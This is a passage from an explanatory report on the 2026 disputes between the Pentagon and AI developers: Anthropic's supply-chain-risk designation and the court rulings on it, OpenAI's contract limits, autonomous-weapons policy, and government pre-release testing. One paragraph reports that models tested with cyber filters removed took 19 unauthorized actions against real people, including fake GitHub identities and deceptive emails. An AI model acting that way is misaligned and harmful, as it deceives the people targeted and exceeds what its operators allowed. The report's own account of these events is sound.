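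Anthropic's exclusion applies whether or not the purchase is legal, so it closes the gap that worries the company. Its weakness is that "mass" has no agreed threshold. The Pentagon's objection to a private veto is strongest if Anthropic sets the threshold, but if the Pentagon sets it, the Pentagon also controls how much the exclusion protects.

None of the three wordings stops the purchase itself. The office could also give the data to another supplier's model with looser terms, so one company's red line protects the public much less than a rule that applies to every supplier.

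### Directive 3000.09

OpenAI's clause on weapons relies on Department of Defense policy, and the main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version, dated January 25, 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that an operator can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

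All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Developers have to test them under realistic conditions, and lawyers have to review them. Many autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems are exempt from this senior review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it for an urgent military need.

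The directive is not a ban, though it is often mistaken for one. Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, as saying that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The word "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgment depends on the situation.

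Policy can limit a drone's autonomy more than its hardware does. Anduril's Altius drones can recognize and track targets and could carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final decision to attack. The Pentagon could drop that step by changing its procedures, without altering the drone.

The term "specific target groups" is also vague. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether it is still attacking a group a human selected or has begun selecting targets itself.

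The larger gap for frontier models is that the directive concerns weapons, while the models mostly work earlier in the process. A model that reads intelligence and ranks fifty possible targets for an officer isn't a weapon under the usual reading, even if the officer approves the whole list in a minute. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 takes a related approach and would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

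A directive is an order within the executive branch, which can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon has to reissue, update or cancel each of its directives every ten years, and Horowitz gave this as the reason for the 2023 revision. In his June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. As of early December, there was no public report of an update, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets Hegseth's January order as a sign that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints.

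Congress could make the requirements harder to remove by putting them in a statute. The U.S. Senate bill *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would add rules for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons to the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. The annual defense authorization act for 2026 already contains a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable sections.

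Even an unchanged policy restrains the military only if people follow it. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported on Pentagon AI projects, including weapons that can recognize targets. Officials acknowledged that such projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

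### Does OpenAI's contract fix the standards in place?

OpenAI says the Pentagon would have to keep to the current surveillance and weapons rules even if the government later loosened them, because the contract refers to those rules "as they exist today". A buyer can agree to follow an old rule after it has lapsed, and the parties could have attached a copy of each rule and agreed that later changes would not count.

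The published wording doesn't do this, with one partial exception. It cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the date fixes the 2023 version, but the sentence containing it covers only verification and testing. The limit on directing autonomous weapons is in the sentence before, which mentions "Department policy" without a date. If a new directive kept the human role but relaxed the testing requirements, OpenAI could fairly argue that the old tests still applied. If the new directive weakened the human role, the contract's limit would probably weaken too.

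The surveillance clauses have the same problem, because "applicable laws" and "applicable DoD directives" would normally mean whichever rules apply when the model is used. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are parts of the laws' names. They can't sensibly mean that the Pentagon agreed to follow the original versions, since Congress has amended both laws many times. The March ban on domestic surveillance would survive a change in the law better than the other clauses, but only if "consistent with applicable laws" doesn't determine what it prohibits.

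An unpublished clause may tie all these references to the rules as they stood at signing. OpenAI has published only selected passages of the agreement, so outsiders can't rule this out. OpenAI's public explanation is evidence of what the company thought it had signed, but weaker evidence of what the Pentagon thought. Based on the published passages, the claim holds for the testing of autonomous weapons and is doubtful for nearly everything else.

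### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

Three months after OpenAI published its terms, Trump issued NSPM-11, which addressed the Pentagon's other concern, that a supplier could make a tool fail. The memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which their missions depend, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule concerns what a company is able to do, an agency can't satisfy it merely by trusting the company's intentions.

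The grammar leaves it unclear whether government approval applies only to modifications. If so, a supplier could never have the power to disable a system, even with permission. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a milder rule, under which no one may disable, degrade or modify a system without prior approval.

On either reading, the rule suits how Claude ran on classified networks, where Anthropic had no access after installation. It fits OpenAI's design badly, because OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over its filters, and the power to tighten them looks like an ability to degrade the system. The Pentagon could remove the conflict by approving each update, but OpenAI would then lose full discretion. OpenAI's right to end the contract raises a similar question, because ending a cloud service also ends the use of the model. NSPM-11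 does not mention filters or define "materially modify", and neither party has publicly explained how the agreement fits the rule.

The memorandum also orders the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to its policies. They may end a contract for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The order covers subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through a company such as Palantir. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this as the backstop to the ban on "kill switches". In its account, the government can't outbuild the frontier companies, so it tries to shape their behavior with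 contracts and penalties.

Companies must not act against a broad set of policies, which includes the rule on disabling systems, rapid adoption of AI, reliability, and a ban on AI that censors free speech or embeds "ideological bias". An agency could therefore accuse a supplier of bad conduct because of how its model answers political questions. The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, which adds no limits on lawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances about civil liberties as lip service.

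Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year if national security requires them, for example to test a model or share intelligence about threats. They must report each exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. Agency heads must also decide what counts as a pattern of conduct, which Trump did not define. Shutting off a working system twice would clearly qualify. An agency could also argue that a company that insists on a red line during negotiations is obstructing the rapid adoption the memorandum calls for, even though the company has not disabled anything.

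## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, Anthropic refused terms that would have let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Within a week, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. That label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). When Trump ordered agencies in June to end contracts with uncooperative suppliers, the Pentagon had already been in court for three months over its treatment of Anthropic.

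### Three months of talks

The dispute began in fall 2025 with talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work was already looser than its commercial one, and by January it allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted these events and described them as largely undisputed.

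From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued mainly on engineering grounds, writing that Anthropic's training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either use. In a January 15 email, he said the company based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

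The Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto has some basis in these talks. Michael said in a later declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon on December 4 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have considered this a concession, since it allowed exceptions. But an officer in the middle of an operation might well prefer a fixed limit to phoning a supplier for permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

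Both sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on February 24. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. He would have to find Anthropic's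 products dangerous to carry out the first threat and essential to carry out the second.

Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably, and that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

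### The orders against Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In a post on Truth Social, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and accused it of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic had shown "arrogance and betrayal" and wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from hosting Claude for a bank or a school.

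Agencies with no military role complied at once. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on its AI service for other agencies, the government's personnel office blocked access, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it was ending all use. The agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders to Anthropic.

The formal justification came after Hegseth's post. Michael's four-page risk memo is dated Monday, March 2, one business day later. Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, and Anthropic received a notice on March 4. The company did not receive one of the determinations itself until March 19, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

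The two sides were still negotiating on the morning of March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei what appears to have been new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had described Anthropic as an "unacceptable national security threat". Also on March 4, The Information published what it said was an internal memo in which Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on the company's failure to support Trump. The talks ended without an agreement.

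### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, both on March 9. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives heads of federal agencies a similar power. Both laws require the official to find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

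| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage covered technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| To what end | To spy through the system or degrade its operation | To spy through the technology, deny or disrupt its use, or otherwise manipulate it |
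| Main procedural safeguard | The secretary must tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work | The agency must first hear the supplier, unless an urgent security interest requires delay |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit |

Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit. Section 3252 also restricts judicial review, but Lawfare explained that a company can still sue on constitutional grounds or argue that an official acted entirely outside the statute. Anthropic therefore challenged the section 3252 designation in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings.

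### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin blocked all three measures on March 26 while the case continued. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. She concluded that the government seemed to want to punish the company. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. The injunction didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, prevent it from lawfully choosing another supplier, or affect the section 4713 designation. The Pentagon's chief technology officer maintained that the ban still stood, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

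On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The most important was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To win that claim, Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures without that speech.

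Lin cited the government's own statements as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology, and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had worked under the two restrictions for two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and recorded no supply-chain concern. It first mentioned such a risk after the disagreement became public.

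Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have reached the same judgment if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't accept this, partly because the lawyers had also said the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have remained a risk even if it had signed.

Her finding is most convincing for Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings. Neither was necessary to protect military systems, and the government conceded that no statute authorized the ban. Her finding is less certain for the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own systems. Hegseth had told Anthropic on February 24 that it could avoid the designation by accepting one contract term. The company then rejected the term and criticized it in the same public statement, so it is hard to tell whether the refusal or the criticism provoked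 him.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. She reasoned that Congress was concerned about covert sabotage by adversaries, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government's account of the danger had also changed. In a March 17 declaration, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude, and the government eventually dropped the claim about remote access.

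At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This is a real problem, but the government conceded that it applies to every developer. Judge Lin concluded that only the government's distrust of Anthropic set the company apart.

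The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure was available but did not explain which ones he had considered.

Finally, Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by punishing it without first giving it notice and a chance to respond. She relied partly on the D.C. Circuit's decision nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Lin reasoned that Anthropic should get at least the same opportunity as Hesai, which was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the government labeled it. Anthropic lost one substantial claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products.

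### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The appeals court had been less receptive from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed, however, to hear the case quickly.

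At the argument on May 19, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that even without the insults and the supposed kill switch, the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She said the Pentagon had to act too quickly to use a milder measure. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a customer who doesn't trust a product can simply stop buying it.

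Dunbar's alternative would not have covered everything, because other contractors could still have used Claude in systems they built for the Pentagon. But Swingle's claim of urgency is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's decision to keep using Claude for up to six months. The danger of removing it abruptly in wartime might explain the delay, but not why the Pentagon couldn't hear Anthropic's side during those months before making a final decision.

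On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which includes principles such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, and has disabled some tasks, such as making biological weapons. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in an overseas military operation. The Pentagon was therefore unsure whether the model would work when needed.

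The majority then had to show that the statute covered this risk. Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that "manipulate" means only to arrange, operate or control something skillfully, and that "deny" means only to decline to allow something. Neither word requires a bad motive, so the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in the case.

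The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government, makes a practical argument for this reading. It argues that a supplier can endanger an operation without intending sabotage. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* gives the example of a vendor that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it. A commander whose software won't carry out an order has the same problem whether the developer was malicious or conscientious.

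The evidence that Claude would refuse was weaker than the majority's summary suggests. One of the earlier refusals was probably at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, which the government raised repeatedly in California. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, not the national security version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to the use of Claude in the overseas operation. These facts don't rule out a refusal in a future emergency, but they make that risk a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic while buying from its competitors, whose models also refuse some requests.

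The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to contest the decision. It also found that Hegseth had acted because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it favored more AI regulation. That finding only partly addresses Lin's earlier finding that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon in public.

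#### Judge Henderson's dissent

In May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said that "for the life of me" she could see no evidence of malice, according to Law&Crime. Her later dissent focuses on what Congress meant by a supply-chain risk. The list in section 4713 begins with sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "otherwise manipulate", in light of the items before it. Henderson concluded from the list and the law's legislative history that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception to subvert a system.

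The statute's text doesn't settle the matter, but two points favor the majority. "Extract data", which is also on the list, does not obviously require malice, and Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010.

Henderson's argument about consequences is harder to answer. She wrote that if any control over a product counts as manipulation, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to manipulate its product. An ordinary license term could then justify a national security designation. Suppose a company sells the Pentagon mapping software that works only on a fixed number of computers and shuts down on others. The company controls the product and denies its use, so under the majority's definitions a defense secretary could at least argue that the company is a supply-chain risk. The requirement that exclusion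 be necessary should prevent the more absurd cases, but only if judges enforce it.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts ruled on different government actions. Lin's decision covers Trump's order, the ban on commercial dealings and the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit considered only the section 4713 designation, which Congress did not allow Lin to review. Neither court has to follow the other's ruling. Because section 3252 refers to "an adversary" and section 4713 to "any person", a company can be covered by section 4713 but not by section 3252.

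The practical results are also compatible. After the court refused to intervene in April, the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but other agencies could continue to work with the company. MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. The decisions in August and September did not change this.

The courts' explanations are much harder to reconcile. Hegseth invoked both statutes on the same day, in the same dispute, with the same adviser's memo in hand. Lin found that he was retaliating for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to a refusal to sign. Judges in different cases can reach different conclusions about motive, but the Supreme Court or another court on appeal would have to decide which explanation is right.

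### The appeals still open

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either with the same three judges or with the full court. The company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's ruling and with precedent.

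Former senior security officials, former heads of the armed services and retired senior officers filed briefs supporting Anthropic before the September ruling. Their support makes it harder to present the case as a dispute between the military and Silicon Valley, though it doesn't settle what the statute means.

Courts rarely grant requests for rehearing by all their judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, nevertheless predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably take the case. Morse noted that the full court had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the split vote and the conflict with Lin's decision also improve Anthropic's chances. If the full court takes the case, it will normally set the September ruling aside while it decides.

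On April 2, the government appealed the March injunction in the California case to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's final judgment in August has since superseded the temporary injunction, so the government now needs to overturn that judgment instead. Lin refused to delay it by even seven days, because the government had complied with the injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

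Until a higher court changes one of the rulings, the Pentagon can continue to exclude Claude, but it cannot stop its contractors from dealing with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work.

### What the designation cost Anthropic

The Pentagon canceled Anthropic's contracts, removed Claude from its systems over the following months, and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. The immediate financial loss was probably small, since the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million when it signed Anthropic's 2025 agreement.

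Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would do much more damage, eliminating 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. The company made these forecasts to persuade a judge, though the government did not rebut them. They also assume that the ban on commercial dealings would remain in force, but Judge Lin blocked it within a month.

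Even in that month, the orders frightened customers with no connection to defense. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic about the consequences of being associated with it. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

The September ruling may have revived some of this caution. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation doesn't require this, but a contractor with thousands of programmers may find it easier to ban Claude than to prove that nobody used it on a Pentagon project.

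Anthropic kept its commercial customers and could still sell to civilian agencies. It also kept dealing with the White House. On April 17, Amodei and senior officials discussed working together on the company's Mythos model, which NASA and other agencies had reportedly begun using. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier. Government lawyers had argued from earlier growth that the designation had done no harm, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was in force at the time. The growth does show that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. A smaller supplier that depends on military contracts might not survive the same treatment.

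### Did it deter other companies?

By May, the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight other companies for classified work. The timing does not prove that they had learned from Anthropic's example, though Lin thought the purpose was to make an example of the company. Hegseth's January strategy already required companies to allow any lawful use, so they would have faced the same demand without the designation. xAI agreed to classified work in February, before the formal designation. If Hegseth was right that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, some of them had no objection to drop.

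OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had just refused, but it also asked for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On March 2, three days after Hegseth's post, it announced stronger wording on surveillance. The threat of a designation evidently did not stop OpenAI from bargaining. It may have affected the form of the agreement, since most of OpenAI's limits refer to existing law and policy, which the Pentagon could accept more easily than a supplier's own rule.

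Successive drafts of the other companies' contracts would be the most useful evidence of whether those companies were deterred. If a company had asked for a restriction in January and dropped it in March, that would suggest that it was deterred. Neither the drafts nor most of the final terms are public.

Trade associations told Lin that their members worried about similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies said the measures threatened to chill professional debate about the technology's dangers. Both groups were supporting Anthropic, and neither named a developer that had changed its terms. Their willingness to criticize the government in court suggests that the designation had not silenced the industry.

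Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, but no other frontier AI company filed a brief there in its own name. The companies may have feared the Pentagon. They also had a commercial reason to stay out of the case, because they were competing for the work Anthropic had lost.

The evidence therefore shows that the orders drove some customers away from Anthropic, but not that they made another developer abandon a red line. The September ruling could have a stronger effect on future negotiations. OpenAI and xAI agreed to classified work before any court had ruled, and by the time the Pentagon announced the eight agreements in May, Lin had blocked most of the measures against Anthropic. A company negotiating today knows that an appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier over a contract term without showing that the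 supplier meant harm.

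## Government access to models before release

Governments have arranged to see some AI models before the public can use them. This access began as safety testing by civilian institutes. In June 2026, President Trump gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which also has its own uses for models that are good at hacking.

### The testing institutes

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed an agreement with the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. The institute would get access to major new models before and after their release, study their abilities and risks, and suggest improvements, but it could not delay a release. In 2025, the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as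 White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials still weren't blocking releases, but the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that the reviews could affect how and when a model reached the public.

Britain's AI Security Institute has access to many of the same models as its US counterpart. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release for skills in areas such as hacking, biology and software engineering. They published their results a few weeks after each model came out.

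For some tests, evaluators receive a less restricted model than customers do, because a filter that blocks requests for hacking help would also hide how well the model can hack. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the British institute turned off important cyber filters on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and gave both models internet access in tests in July 2026. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. A test copy can therefore be more dangerous than the finished product, and it may also be more useful to an agency that wants a model without refusals.

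The 2024 agreements, as announced, set no minimum period for testing. Evaluators need one because a company could otherwise hand over a model two days before launch and still say it had provided early access.

The public terms don't specify what the institutes may publish either. The White House has settled the question in the United States for now by telling CAISI to stop publishing assessments. The center had published several, including one of the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the order, and reports that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. The British institute disclosed the 19 unauthorized actions, so Americans learned about a danger in two American models from a foreign government.

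CAISI had already lost much of its standing. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, in April after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website that described the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without saying why. Members of both parties objected to the ban on publishing. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House in June that CAISI should be able to publish its research where possible, because companies that build and test models benefit from it (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to justify the removals and the blocked reports (Khanna (2026)).

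### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It offered the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing to help them fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia were among the first to get it, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* puts the group at around 40 organizations and notes that some people were skeptical of Anthropic's warnings.

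The NSA was reportedly one of the 40, despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. According to Curry's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* (2026), the agency used Mythos to scan its own systems for weaknesses. The original report relied on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). NASA reportedly had the model too, but there is no official list of the other agencies that did. The Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on September 3, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

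Anthropic chose the first recipients. When it proposed adding roughly 70 more companies, for a total of about 120 organizations, the White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The concern about computing power makes most sense if officials feared that new customers would slow the government's own use of the model. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional recipients with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). No known law required the company to ask permission, but it had good reason to listen because the White House was also considering whether to bring Anthropic back into federal use.

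Mythos also changed the administration's general approach, which had been to regulate AI as little as possible. By early May, officials were considering a plan to make the Pentagon test the safety of any model used by federal, state or local government, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). Trump did not include that requirement in the order he signed a month later.

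### The executive order of June 2

Trump planned to sign Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) in May, but called off the signing over concerns that it would hold back American companies in competing with China, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access to a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the final order set the limit at 30 (BGR, 2026).

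The order gave officials 60 days to create a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. A model whose ability passes a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
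3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though many news reports describe them as the last month before public release. The order does not specify how long partners have access before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than a month. The order also does not cover models that companies keep for internal use, because the process depends on a planned release.

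The order covers models based solely on their hacking ability. It would not cover a model that was unusually helpful to someone designing a pathogen but mediocre at breaking into computers.

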